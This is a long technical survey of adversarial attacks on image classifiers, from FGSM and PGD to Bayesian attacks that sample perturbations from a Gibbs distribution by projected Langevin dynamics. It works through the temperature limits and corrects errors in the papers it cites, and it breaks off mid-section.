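# Bayesian adversarial attacks: sampling perturbations from a Gibbs distribution instead of maximising the loss

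## Adversarial perturbations and the projected gradient attack

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model give a wrong answer. The best-studied case is image recognition, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into an incorrect one. Researchers use such attacks mostly to measure a model's robustness, usually as the share of images it still gets right under attack. The standard attacks use optimisation to search for the single most damaging change. A Bayesian adversarial attack instead draws the change at random from a probability distribution that gives more weight to more damaging changes. It reuses most of the methods of the optimising attacks, so this section describes those first.

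### The attacker's problem

A classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each possible label. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the model predicts the label with the highest probability. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the model does on an image whose true label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to y. This loss is near zero when the model is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probability of y approaches zero.

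The attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x. If the model classifies x correctly and x+δ wrongly, x+δ is an adversarial example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn the whole image a uniform grey. The attacker must therefore choose δ from the ε-ball, the set of perturbations whose norm is at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number in the image, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ.

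For colour images the common setting is the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255. Image files store the red, green and blue value of each pixel as an integer from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by at most 8. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark built from published defences, treats 8/255 as standard for two image collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs), and 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 values. With up to 17 options for each, the ball holds up to about 10^3780 distinct perturbations. Nobody can try them all, and the attacker has to solve this problem some other way:

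max L(x+δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker wants a wrong label and uses high loss as a proxy for it, but high loss does not guarantee a wrong label. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two perturbations of the same image. The first leaves the true label with a probability of only 30%, but no other label has more, so the attack fails with a loss of 1.196. The second leaves the true label with 35% and gives a wrong label 57%, so the attack succeeds with a lower loss of 1.057. The paper reports such failures in 1.5% to 3% of cases. The problem is small, but it also affects attacks that sample perturbations in proportion to some function of the loss.

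### One signed step

The cheapest attack computes a single gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by the full distance ε in the direction that raises the loss. This step would reach the exact maximum over the ℓ∞ ball if the loss were linear in the input, and it is also exact for logistic regression.

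Such a small perturbation works mostly because its effects add up across inputs. In a linear model with n inputs whose weights have average size m, the signed step shifts the output by ε·m·n, which grows with n even though no single input moves by more than ε. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its signs match those of the weights only about half the time, so the contributions mostly cancel. If the weights all have the same size, noise of ±ε typically shifts the output by ε·m·√n, which on a CIFAR-10 image is about 55 times less than the shift from FGSM.

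Goodfellow and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained on noise. One of their digit classifiers misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. Training on FGSM examples cut the error rate for that kind of network to 17.9%, while training on images with random ±ε noise left it at 86.2%. So an attacker who samples perturbations at random has to bias the sampling heavily towards high loss, or the perturbations will have almost no effect.

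### Many steps, and training against them

A neural network's loss is only roughly linear, and the approximation gets worse as ε grows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇L(x+δₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is projection, which moves a point outside the ε-ball to the nearest point inside it. In the ℓ∞ norm, projection clips each coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε. In the ℓ2 norm, it shrinks δ to length ε if δ is too long, and the step usually follows the gradient divided by its own length. In both cases the attacker also keeps the pixel values of x+δ within their legal range. (The word "descent" is a leftover from optimisation, where the habit is to minimise. The attacker is descending on minus the loss.)

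Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack. They began each run at a random point in the ball. In their harder tests they also used restarts, running the attack again from new random points and counting an image as broken if any run found a misclassified point. A CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attack had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images. Its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM, and the stronger PGD attack lowered this to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

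The same work put attack and defence into one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x+δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, on which L depends, and E is the average over the data. In practice, adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the inner maximum for each batch of training images, then takes an ordinary gradient step on θ using the perturbed images. Training against a weak attack can leave the network vulnerable to stronger ones. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large ε fitted the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Strengthening the attack with more PGD steps slows training, because each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network for every batch.

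### What PGD finds, and what it misses

The loss is not concave in δ, so where PGD ends up depends on where it started. On a concave function, which has a single peak, small enough uphill steps lead to the top from anywhere. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) call the exact optimum very difficult to find. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) write that gradient attacks do not guarantee even a near-optimal perturbation, and they class random starts and restarts as heuristics.

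In 2017, Mądry and colleagues found evidence that PGD loses little by stopping at local maxima. They ran it on each of a handful of test images from 100,000 random starting points, until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball and lay at nearly right angles to each other. Along the straight line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

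The conjecture has held up only partly. Even in their own tests, restarts strengthened the attack, lowering robust accuracy on MNIST from 93.2% after one run of 40 steps to 90.4% after twenty such runs. Presumably a slightly higher loss is sometimes enough to cause a misclassification. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later traced failures of PGD to two of its components.

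PGD's fixed step size lets the loss level off too early. Auto-PGD instead starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. The cross-entropy loss is a second weakness. When a model gives the true label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. On one CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left robust accuracy at 79.7%. Robust accuracy fell to 41.2% when Auto-PGD used a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scores and targeted particular wrong labels. Noisy gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss would get just as little guidance from the gradient when it rounds to zero.

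Croce and Hein also tested Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. On the MNIST model from Mądry's group, it reduced robust accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 89.8% for Auto-PGD with five random restarts. On that model, then, the ball contained some adversarial perturbations that Auto-PGD missed.

Of the 2017 experiment's findings, only the scatter of the perturbations still holds. If many different perturbations do nearly equal damage, the one PGD returns depends partly on where it happened to start.

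### White-box and transfer attacks

Everything so far assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the target model and can compute its gradients. Attackers often lack this access, but they can craft δ on a surrogate model and use it against the target, which is called a transfer attack. This works because, as Goodfellow and colleagues stress, models with different designs and different training data often misclassify the same adversarial examples. Transfer attacks are less effective than white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 network that had 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD had 64.2% when the perturbations came from an independently trained copy of itself, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on clean images.

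An attack that is better at maximising the surrogate's loss can transfer worse. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) crafted perturbations on one ImageNet classifier, Inception v3 (the surrogate), and tested them on another, Inception v4 (the hidden target). FGSM succeeded 72.3% of the time on the surrogate and 28.2% on the target, while the many-step version (PGD without the random start) succeeded 100% of the time on the surrogate but only 22.8% on the target. They attribute this to greedy steps dropping into a poor local maximum specific to the surrogate, so that δ "overfits" the surrogate much as a model overfits its training data.

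Their remedy is momentum, a running total of past gradients that carries the search over small bumps:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇L(x+δₜ, y) / ‖∇L(x+δₜ, y)‖₁

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The number μ sets how slowly the influence of old gradients fades, and μ = 0 gives the plain many-step attack. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute values) stops a step with an unusually large gradient from outweighing the others. Momentum kept the success rate on the surrogate at 100% and raised the transfer rate to 48.8%. The momentum attack's success rate was only 15.1% against a version of Inception v3 whose training included other models' adversarial examples.

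### How researchers measure robustness now

The standard white-box evaluation since 2020 has been AutoAttack, in which Croce and Hein combine four attacks with fixed settings. These are Auto-PGD with two different losses, FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, 13 had robust accuracy more than ten points below the published figure. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* scores models with AutoAttack and also invites attacks tailored to a particular defence, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. Some groups trim it to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, cuts 100 steps to 40 and tests a quarter of the images. Stronger attacks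 exist. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites one that beats AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, and Liu and colleagues report that their single attack roughly matches AutoAttack and that the two together do better than either. Plain PGD makes models look more robust than AutoAttack does. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method at 8/255 scores 51.3% under 50-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. An attack that beat plain PGD by a point or two in 2018 or 2020 may therefore be much weaker than the current standard, and a defence tested only against PGD may be weaker than it looked.

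### Sampling instead of maximising

FGSM, PGD and the momentum attack each return one perturbation, chosen to make the loss as high as possible. This may not always be the right target, because the maximum generally cannot be found, many scattered perturbations have nearly as high a loss, and on a surrogate model the highest-loss perturbation the attacker can find may be the wrong one to use. Robey and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the loss, the min-max problem has an equivalent form in which the inner maximum is taken over probability distributions on the ball, so even worst-case training does not strictly require finding the worst perturbation.

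The Bayesian attacks fix such a distribution in advance, with density proportional to exp(γ·L(x+δ, y)), and usually sample from it by adding random noise to the gradient steps. Each draw sacrifices some loss, but the draws are more varied. Whether sampling is worthwhile depends on how often a draw still fools the model, whether it transfers to hidden models more often than a PGD perturbation does, and what a model learns from training on it.

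## The Gibbs distribution over perturbations and its temperature

A Bayesian attack gives every perturbation in the ε-ball a probability density that rises exponentially with the loss:

π(δ) = exp(γ·L(x+δ, y)) / Z(γ) if ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and π(δ) = 0 otherwise

This is the Gibbs distribution, which physicists use for the states of a system at a given temperature. The constant Z(γ) is the integral of exp(γ·L(x+δ, y)) over the ball, and dividing by it makes the total probability 1. The parameter γ is the inverse temperature, so a higher temperature means a smaller γ. In *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025) call π the Bayesian adversarial distribution and describe ε as controlling the range of the attack and γ its focus.

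The definition only works if Z(γ) is finite. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) proves this for any loss that is continuous on the set of legal images, and the same argument applies to the ε-ball. A continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a maximum, so exp(γL) has one too and its integral over the set is finite.

Z(γ) is an integral over thousands of dimensions, but it cancels when the attacker compares two perturbations:

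π(δ₁) / π(δ₂) = exp( γ·[L(x+δ₁, y) − L(x+δ₂, y)] )

So only differences in loss matter. For the cross-entropy loss, exp(γL) equals p^(−γ), where p is the probability the model gives to the true label. At γ = 1, a perturbation that halves p has twice the density. At γ = 1,000, an advantage of just 0.01 in loss multiplies the density by e^10, or about 22,000. Doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling γ, so a value of γ means little without the scale of the loss it goes with. (Code that averages the loss over a batch of images instead of summing it changes the effective γ for each image.)

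Ding and colleagues plot the density for a single input value with loss (δ − 0.1)²/2. The loss is highest at the left end of the ball, δ = −ε. With ε = 0.4, it ranges from 0 at δ = 0.1 to 0.125 at the left end. The density at the left end is only about 1% above its lowest value at γ = 0.1, and 3.5 times its lowest value at γ = 10. At γ = 1,000, nearly all the probability is close to the left end. A smaller ball needs a larger γ to concentrate the density to the same degree. With ε = 0.025, the loss varies by only 0.005 across the ball, so even at γ = 1,000 the density at the left end is only about 150 times that at the right end.

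### Why the attack is called Bayesian

Bayes' theorem multiplies a prior, which represents beliefs before seeing any data, by a likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and normalises the product to give the posterior. In the attack, the prior is the uniform distribution on the ε-ball, exp(γL) takes the place of the likelihood, and the posterior is the Gibbs distribution. The attacker starts with no preference among the allowed perturbations and then shifts probability towards those with higher loss. Only the perturbation δ is random. The model's parameters stay fixed, whereas a Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over them.

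The factor exp(γL) is not an ordinary likelihood. In Bayesian learning the likelihood is exp(−L), which for the cross-entropy loss is p, the model's probability for the observed label. These probabilities sum to 1 over all possible labels. The attacker's factor is p^(−γ), which is at least 1 for every label. With ten classes and γ = 1, it sums to at least 100 over the labels, and the sum varies with δ, so dividing by a constant cannot normalise it. Ding and colleagues accordingly write that it does not correspond to a particular noise model.

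They compare the attack to Bayesian forgetting, which removes a dataset's influence from a posterior. At γ = 1, the attacker's exp(L) exactly cancels the learner's exp(−L). But forgetting changes the distribution of the parameters, whereas the attacker changes the input.

We can construct a genuine likelihood by adding a coin toss. Let L_max be the highest loss in the ball. Suppose we draw δ uniformly from the ball, toss a coin that lands heads with probability exp(γ·(L − L_max)), and keep δ only if the coin lands heads. The perturbations we keep follow the Gibbs distribution exactly, and the observed data is that the coin landed heads. But the coin corresponds to nothing in the world, so the Bayesian reading is mostly a way of organising the attack and doesn't justify any particular γ.

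The prior is a separate choice. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, 2023) replaces the hard ball with a "distance distribution" that favours images similar to the original. The paper studies targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong label, so the other factor rewards low loss on that label. If the distance is the squared ℓ2 norm, the distance distribution is a Gaussian centred on the original image. The paper also uses generative models trained on variations of that image, so that the attack can change many pixels by a large amount while the picture still looks natural.

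A soft prior of this kind does not guarantee that ‖δ‖ stays below ε. A large enough increase in the loss can outweigh the penalty for distance, so success rates under such a prior are not comparable with robust accuracy at a fixed ε. The rest of the analysis uses the uniform prior on the ball.

### Sampling as maximisation with a price on concentration

There is an exact relation between drawing from the Gibbs distribution and maximising the loss. Let u be the uniform distribution on the ball, let q be any distribution the attacker might use, and write E_q[L] for the average loss when δ comes from q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖u) = E_q[log q − log u] measures how far q departs from u. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The relation is:

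(1/γ)·log E_u[exp(γL)] = max over q of { E_q[L] − KL(q‖u)/γ }

The proof takes a few lines. Write M for E_u[exp(γL)], so that π = u·exp(γL)/M. Taking logarithms gives log π = log u + γL − log M, and putting this into the divergence between q and π gives:

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖u) − γ·E_q[L] + log M

Divide by γ and rearrange:

(1/γ)·log M = E_q[L] − KL(q‖u)/γ + KL(q‖π)/γ

The left side does not depend on q. The last term on the right is never negative, so the rest of the right side is at most the left side, with equality only when q = π. The Gibbs distribution is therefore the unique maximiser.

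*Information on trajectories* (2026) states the equality in this form, with the extra divergence term. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) calls the version with the maximum the Donsker–Varadhan formula, after work from 1975. The idea is much older, and *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) describes it as essentially Gibbs' principle from statistical physics.

The attacker maximises the average loss minus a penalty, which is the temperature 1/γ times the KL divergence of q from uniform noise u. If q is uniform on a region that fills a fraction f of the ball, then KL(q‖u) = log(1/f), so halving the region increases the penalty by (log 2)/γ, or about 0.69/γ. The attacker should halve the region only if this raises the average loss by more than that.

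Without the KL term, the best q puts all its probability on maximisers of the loss, and a single maximiser is enough. The average loss then equals L_max, and randomising cannot raise it further. PGD searches for such a maximiser. With the KL term, q has to spread out at any finite γ, because a single point has zero volume and putting all the probability there makes the divergence from u infinite.

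In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use this penalised objective. Their attacker maximises the expected loss minus β times the divergence from uniform, and the solution is the Gibbs distribution with γ = 1/β. They add the penalty because the expected loss alone is linear in q and can have many equally good solutions. The penalty makes the objective strongly concave, so it has exactly one solution.

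The identity also shows that, among all distributions on the ball with the same average loss, the Gibbs distribution is the closest to uniform. It therefore gives the attacker the most varied perturbations available at that loss. The derivative of the average loss with respect to γ is the variance of the loss across draws, so unless the loss is constant, raising γ increases the average loss. It also makes the perturbations less varied.

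### The two temperature limits

As γ goes to 0, exp(γL) goes to 1 everywhere and the Gibbs distribution becomes uniform noise on the ball, which is a very weak attack.

As γ goes to infinity, the probability gathers on the perturbations with the highest loss. Choose a small margin η and ask how likely a draw is to fall short of L_max by at least η. If V is the volume of the ball and V′ is the volume of the perturbations whose loss is within η/2 of L_max, then:

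P(L ≤ L_max − η) ≤ (V/V′)·exp(−γη/2)

The right side goes to zero as γ grows, for any η. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (Bras, 2021) proves the general version, which requires little more than a bounded function and finite integrals. A continuous loss on the ε-ball meets these conditions. But V/V′ can be extremely large in high dimensions, and γ has to be large enough to offset it.

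When the loss has several maximisers, it is harder to determine how the probability is divided among them as the temperature falls to zero. The standard reference, Hwang's *Laplace's Method Revisited* (1980), covers continuous energy functions. The energy here is −L, so the points of lowest energy are the maximisers of the loss. If the Gibbs distributions converge, their limit puts all its probability on these points. When the maximisers form smooth surfaces and the loss is smooth enough, the limit can be written as a distribution over the surfaces of highest dimension.

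In the preprint of *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024) mistakenly write that ordinary adversarial training is identical to training against draws from the Gibbs distribution when γ = 0. At γ = 0 the draws are uniform noise. The journal version gives the correct limit, γ → ∞.

Like the preprint, the journal version states that the limit is the uniform distribution over the global maximisers. A footnote gives conditions under which this should hold, for instance that the loss is three times differentiable and has finitely many maximisers, but these conditions are not sufficient. Bras restates Hwang's result that, when there are finitely many isolated peaks, each peak gets a weight proportional to det(H)^(−1/2), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy at that peak. A sharply curved peak has less volume near its top and so gets less weight. *Finite-Nudge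 Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025) states that the weights are equal only when all the determinants are equal.

Small differences in curvature have large effects in high dimensions. Suppose two peaks on a 3,072-dimensional ball have the same height, but one curves 1% more than the other in every direction. The flatter peak then gets about four million times the weight. (This preference for flat maxima matters again for transfer attacks.)

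The formula with H also assumes that the peaks lie inside the ball, but the worst perturbations often lie on its boundary, where the loss is still increasing outward. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Laplace method* lists a maximum at an end point with non-zero slope as a separate case. In one dimension, such an end point gets a mass proportional to 1/(γ·slope), while an interior peak of the same height gets one proportional to 1/√γ, so the interior peak's share of the probability tends to 1 as γ → ∞.

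None of this affects the main claim of Ding and colleagues. All global maximisers have the same loss, so the average loss approaches L_max however the probability divides among them. This holds for any continuous loss, which is useful because many networks are not three times differentiable.

The limit also gives little information about how close the distribution is to it at a finite γ. Near an interior peak with ordinary curvature, draws lie at a distance of order 1/√γ from the top in each direction. Bras studies flatter peaks. If the loss falls only with the fourth power of the distance in some direction, the spread in that direction shrinks like γ^(−1/4), much more slowly.

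### A linear loss in 3,072 dimensions

A linear loss allows an exact calculation. Near x, approximate the loss by L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i, and use the ℓ∞ ball, so that each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε. (This ignores the legal range of pixel values.) The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the Gibbs density splits into one factor per pixel value and the coordinates are independent. Each δᵢ has a density proportional to exp(γgᵢδᵢ) on its interval. Integrating gives its average:

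E[δᵢ] = sign(gᵢ)·ε·(coth(aᵢ) − 1/aᵢ), where aᵢ = γ·|gᵢ|·ε

Here coth is the hyperbolic cotangent, (e^a + e^(−a))/(e^a − e^(−a)). FGSM moves every value by the full ε, so if all the gradient entries have the same size |g|, a draw from the Gibbs distribution raises the loss on average by a fraction coth(a) − 1/a of FGSM's increase. This fraction is about a/3 for small a and about 1 − 1/a for large a.

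Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, |g| = 0.01 and ε = 8/255. FGSM raises the loss by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. The average gain of a draw depends on γ as follows:

| γ | a | Share of FGSM's gain | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 32,000 | 10 | 90% | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 31 | 97% | 0.93 |

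At γ = 1,000, each pixel value has only a 58% probability of moving in the harmful direction. In Ding and colleagues' one-dimensional plot, the same γ concentrates almost all the probability at one end of the widest interval, so low-dimensional plots don't reliably show what a given γ does to an image.

Drawing more samples does not help much either, because the gain is a sum of 3,072 independent terms and varies little from draw to draw. At γ = 1,000 its standard deviation is about 0.01. The best of a thousand draws would typically gain around 0.13, so an attacker who wants a gain of 0.9 has to raise γ.

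The required γ grows with the dimension because concentrating the distribution adds a penalty for every coordinate. Suppose an attacker restricts each pixel value to the harmful half of its range and draws uniformly from that half. This gains 0.48, half of what FGSM gains, but it also halves the volume 3,072 times, which adds a penalty of 3,072 × 0.69/γ. At γ = 1,000 the penalty is 2.1, far more than the gain, and the attacker matches uniform noise only when γ reaches about 4,400. If G is FGSM's total gain and n is the number of pixel values, then a = γG/n, so for a fixed G, γ must grow in proportion to n to keep the same share of the gain. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if G is still 0.96, reaching 90% requires a γ of about 1.6 million.

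This extends beyond the ℓ∞ ball. Kalai and Vempala (2006), in *Simulated Annealing for Convex Optimization*, prove that for a linear objective on any convex set, a Gibbs draw falls short of the optimum by an average of at most n times the temperature, or n/γ in loss. With n = 3,072 and γ = 32,000, the bound is 0.096, or 10% of the available gain of 0.96, which matches the table. At γ = 1,000 it is 3.1, which exceeds the whole available gain, so the bound is uninformative.

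The numbers in the table depend heavily on G. If some perturbation could raise the loss by 20 instead of 0.96, and the loss were still roughly linear, then γ = 1,500 would be enough to get 90% of the gain. The same γ can therefore produce a strong attack on a fragile model and nearly random noise on a robust one, whose loss rises less within the same ball. Comparing models at a fixed γ partly measures how their temperatures differ relative to the loss.

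The coin-tossing method is impractical for attackers. In the example, at γ = 1,000, where the distribution is still quite close to uniform, a uniformly drawn perturbation would survive the coin toss with a probability of about 10^(−397). Noisy gradient steps avoid this problem because they need only the gradient of log π, which is γ∇L inside the ball.

### One draw or the average of many

An attacker still has to use the Gibbs distribution to choose a perturbation. A sample attack uses a single draw, while a mean attack averages many draws to approximate the mean of the distribution. The mean lies in the ball because the ball is convex, but its loss can be very different from that of a typical draw.

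For a linear loss, the loss at the mean perturbation is exactly the average loss of the draws, but the mean changes the image much less because averaging removes the noise. With equal gradient entries and γ = 1,000, the mean moves each pixel value by only about 0.10ε, always in the harmful direction, whereas a single draw moves each value by about 0.58ε (root mean square), largely at random. An attacker could recover the FGSM perturbation by multiplying the mean by 9.6, while scaling up a single draw would mostly amplify noise.

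When the gradient entries differ in size, the direction of the mean perturbation depends on the temperature. At small γ the mean is approximately proportional to the gradient, because coth(a) − 1/a is about a/3 for small a. At large γ each entry of the mean approaches ±ε, which gives the FGSM perturbation.

If the draws fall in one region where the loss is concave, such as the top of a single hill, then by Jensen's inequality the loss at their mean is at least their average loss, so the mean is at least as strong an attack as a random draw is on average. If the loss is convex over the region the draws cover, the inequality reverses.

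The extreme case is the loss L = δ² on the interval from −ε to ε. The loss is largest at both ends, and the Gibbs distribution is symmetric, so its mean is 0 at every temperature. A perturbation of 0 leaves the input unchanged and gives the lowest loss. A single draw at large γ lands near one of the ends, where the loss is close to its maximum.

Ding and colleagues' loss (δ − 0.1)²/2 with ε = 0.4 falls between these cases, since the left end is higher than the right. Without a perturbation the loss is 0.005. At γ = 10, the draws have an average loss of 0.045, but the loss at their mean, δ = −0.06, is only 0.014. At γ = 1,000, nearly all the draws lie at the left end, and both attacks reach about 0.124 out of a possible 0.125. A large γ can therefore make the mean attack effective if one region has a strictly higher loss than all the others, but not if several regions tie, unless differences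 in curvature or slope favour one of them.

Real networks may well have many such regions. The local maxima that Mądry and colleagues found lay at nearly right angles to each other, and the average of 100 equally long perturbations at right angles has a tenth of their length. Averaging keeps whatever the perturbations have in common, such as a shared component along the gradient, and cancels most of the rest. Bayesian prediction usually avoids this problem because it averages the model's outputs over the posterior, whereas the mean attack averages the perturbations before running the model.

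## Langevin sampling inside the ball, compared with projected gradient steps

Both the sample attack and the mean attack need draws from the Gibbs distribution, and Langevin dynamics is the usual way to get them. The perturbation drifts up the gradient of the loss, random noise shakes it, and a rule at the boundary keeps it inside the ε-ball. Ding and colleagues start from the equation

dδ = γ∇L dt + √2 dW

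The time t only measures how long the simulation has run. W is Brownian motion, so in a short time dt the last term adds Gaussian noise of variance 2dt to each pixel value. When δ reaches the boundary, a further term, called the reflection term, pushes it straight inwards just far enough to keep it in the ball.

### Why the motion settles on the Gibbs distribution

Picture a large cloud of perturbations that all follow this equation independently (in some attacks the particles also interact), and let ρ be the density of the cloud. The drift carries the cloud uphill with a flow of γρ∇L. The noise spreads it from crowded regions into emptier ones with a flow of −∇ρ. The net flow is

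J = γρ∇L − ∇ρ

For the Gibbs density π, log π equals γL plus a constant, so ∇π = γπ∇L and the probability flow J is zero at every point. A cloud that starts with density π therefore keeps it. Reflection requires that no probability crosses the boundary, which holds because J is zero there too. Mane and Boukardagha (2025) use the same zero-flow condition to identify the long-run distribution in *Convergence of Reflected Langevin Diffusion for Constrained Sampling*.

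The argument shows that the Gibbs distribution is a stationary distribution, but it does not rule out others. In *Reflected Anchored Langevin Algorithms*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that it is the only one for a broader family of equations on bounded convex sets with a smooth boundary, and that convergence to it is exponential in time. The ℓ2 ball meets their conditions, but the ℓ∞ ball is a cube, whose edges and corners violate the smoothness assumption.

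### From the equation to an algorithm

A computer has to take steps of finite size. Rescaling time by γ turns the equation into dδ = ∇L dt + √(2/γ) dW, which has the same long-run distribution. Holding the gradient fixed for a time h and projecting at the end gives projected Langevin sampling:

δ ← Π( δ + h∇L(x+δ, y) + √(2h/γ)·w )

Here w contains an independent standard Gaussian number for each pixel value. *Projected Stochastic Gradient Langevin Algorithms for Constrained Sampling and Non-Convex Learning* (Lamperski, 2020) analyses this update, allowing for randomly sampled gradients. The projection has a theoretical basis. *Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo* (Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec, 2015) shows that for a path that moves in jumps, the rule for reflection reduces to projection after each jump.

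The standard deviation s of the noise in each step has to shrink in proportion to the square root of the step size h. Over a fixed time t, the algorithm takes t/h steps, and their drifts add up to about t∇L however small h is. The variances of the noise add up to s²t/h, which stays constant as h shrinks only if s² is proportional to h. If s shrinks in proportion to h instead, the total variance goes to zero and only gradient ascent remains. Bubeck and colleagues use this scaling to distinguish their sampler from stochastic gradient descent, which standard results guarantee will find a minimum when the variance of its noise is of smaller order than the step size.

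The constant follows from a general formula that Mane and Boukardagha give. An equation with drift −∇f and noise σ dW has a long-run density proportional to exp(−2f/σ²). Here f = −L and σ² = s²/h, so the density is proportional to exp((2h/s²)·L), and the inverse temperature is

2h/s²

Setting this equal to γ gives s = √(2h/γ). The formula is also a quick way to check any published update, since it depends only on the factor multiplying the gradient and the size of the noise.

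The update in Ding and colleagues' preprint fails the check, because all four of its algorithms give the noise factor as γ⁻¹√(2h). This makes s² = 2h/γ² and the inverse temperature γ², so the algorithms as printed target exp(γ²L) instead of exp(γL). The continuous equation in the same preprint is correct, so the error probably came from dividing both of its terms by γ without rescaling time. The error makes no difference at γ = 1, which they use for training. At γ = 1,000, which they use to attack digit classifiers, the printed update has an inverse temperature of a million and noise about 32 times smaller than it should be. When γ is below 1, the noise is too large, by a factor of about 32 at γ = 0.001.

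### Setting the two updates side by side

PGD, with its step size α, and projected Langevin sampling compare as follows:

| | PGD | Projected Langevin sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Random point in the ball | Random point, whose influence should fade |
| Gradient | Sign only, so every pixel value moves by α | Raw gradient times h |
| Noise | None after the start | Standard deviation √(2h/γ) per pixel value |
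| Projection | Keeps δ in the ball | Keeps δ in the ball and stands in for reflection |
| When to stop | When the loss stops rising | When the distribution of δ stops changing |
| What to return | The last point or the one with the highest loss | The last point, whatever its loss |

The last two rows matter because they can affect whether the result is a draw from the Gibbs distribution at the stated γ. An attacker running PGD can watch the loss and stop when it levels off, but a sampler's loss keeps fluctuating even after the distribution has settled. Stopping at a high value, or keeping the best point of the run, makes a better attack but favours higher losses than the Gibbs distribution does. Ding's group returns the last point for the sample attack. For the mean attack, they average every point along one path, including those from before the run has settled.

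*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes PGD as a special case of a Langevin sampler. This is roughly right, because as γ goes to infinity at a fixed h, the noise disappears and the update becomes δ ← Π(δ + h∇L), which is projected gradient ascent. Taking the sign of the gradient then gives PGD.

But the order of the limits matters. If the run lasts long enough to settle at each temperature, and the temperature then falls to zero, the samples concentrate on the global maxima of the loss. Without noise from the start, the run climbs to whichever local maximum lies uphill and stays there. PGD behaves this second way, so the theory of the Gibbs distribution at high γ doesn't guarantee anything about what PGD finds.

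### What the sign does to the guarantee

If an attacker keeps the noise but replaces h∇L with α·sign(∇L), the samples in one dimension still follow a Gibbs-like distribution, but with a function V in place of the loss. The density is proportional to exp((2α/s²)·V), where V has slope 1 wherever the loss rises and −1 wherever it falls. V therefore depends on how far the loss keeps rising but not on how steeply, so a tall, narrow peak of the loss can get less probability than a low, broad one.

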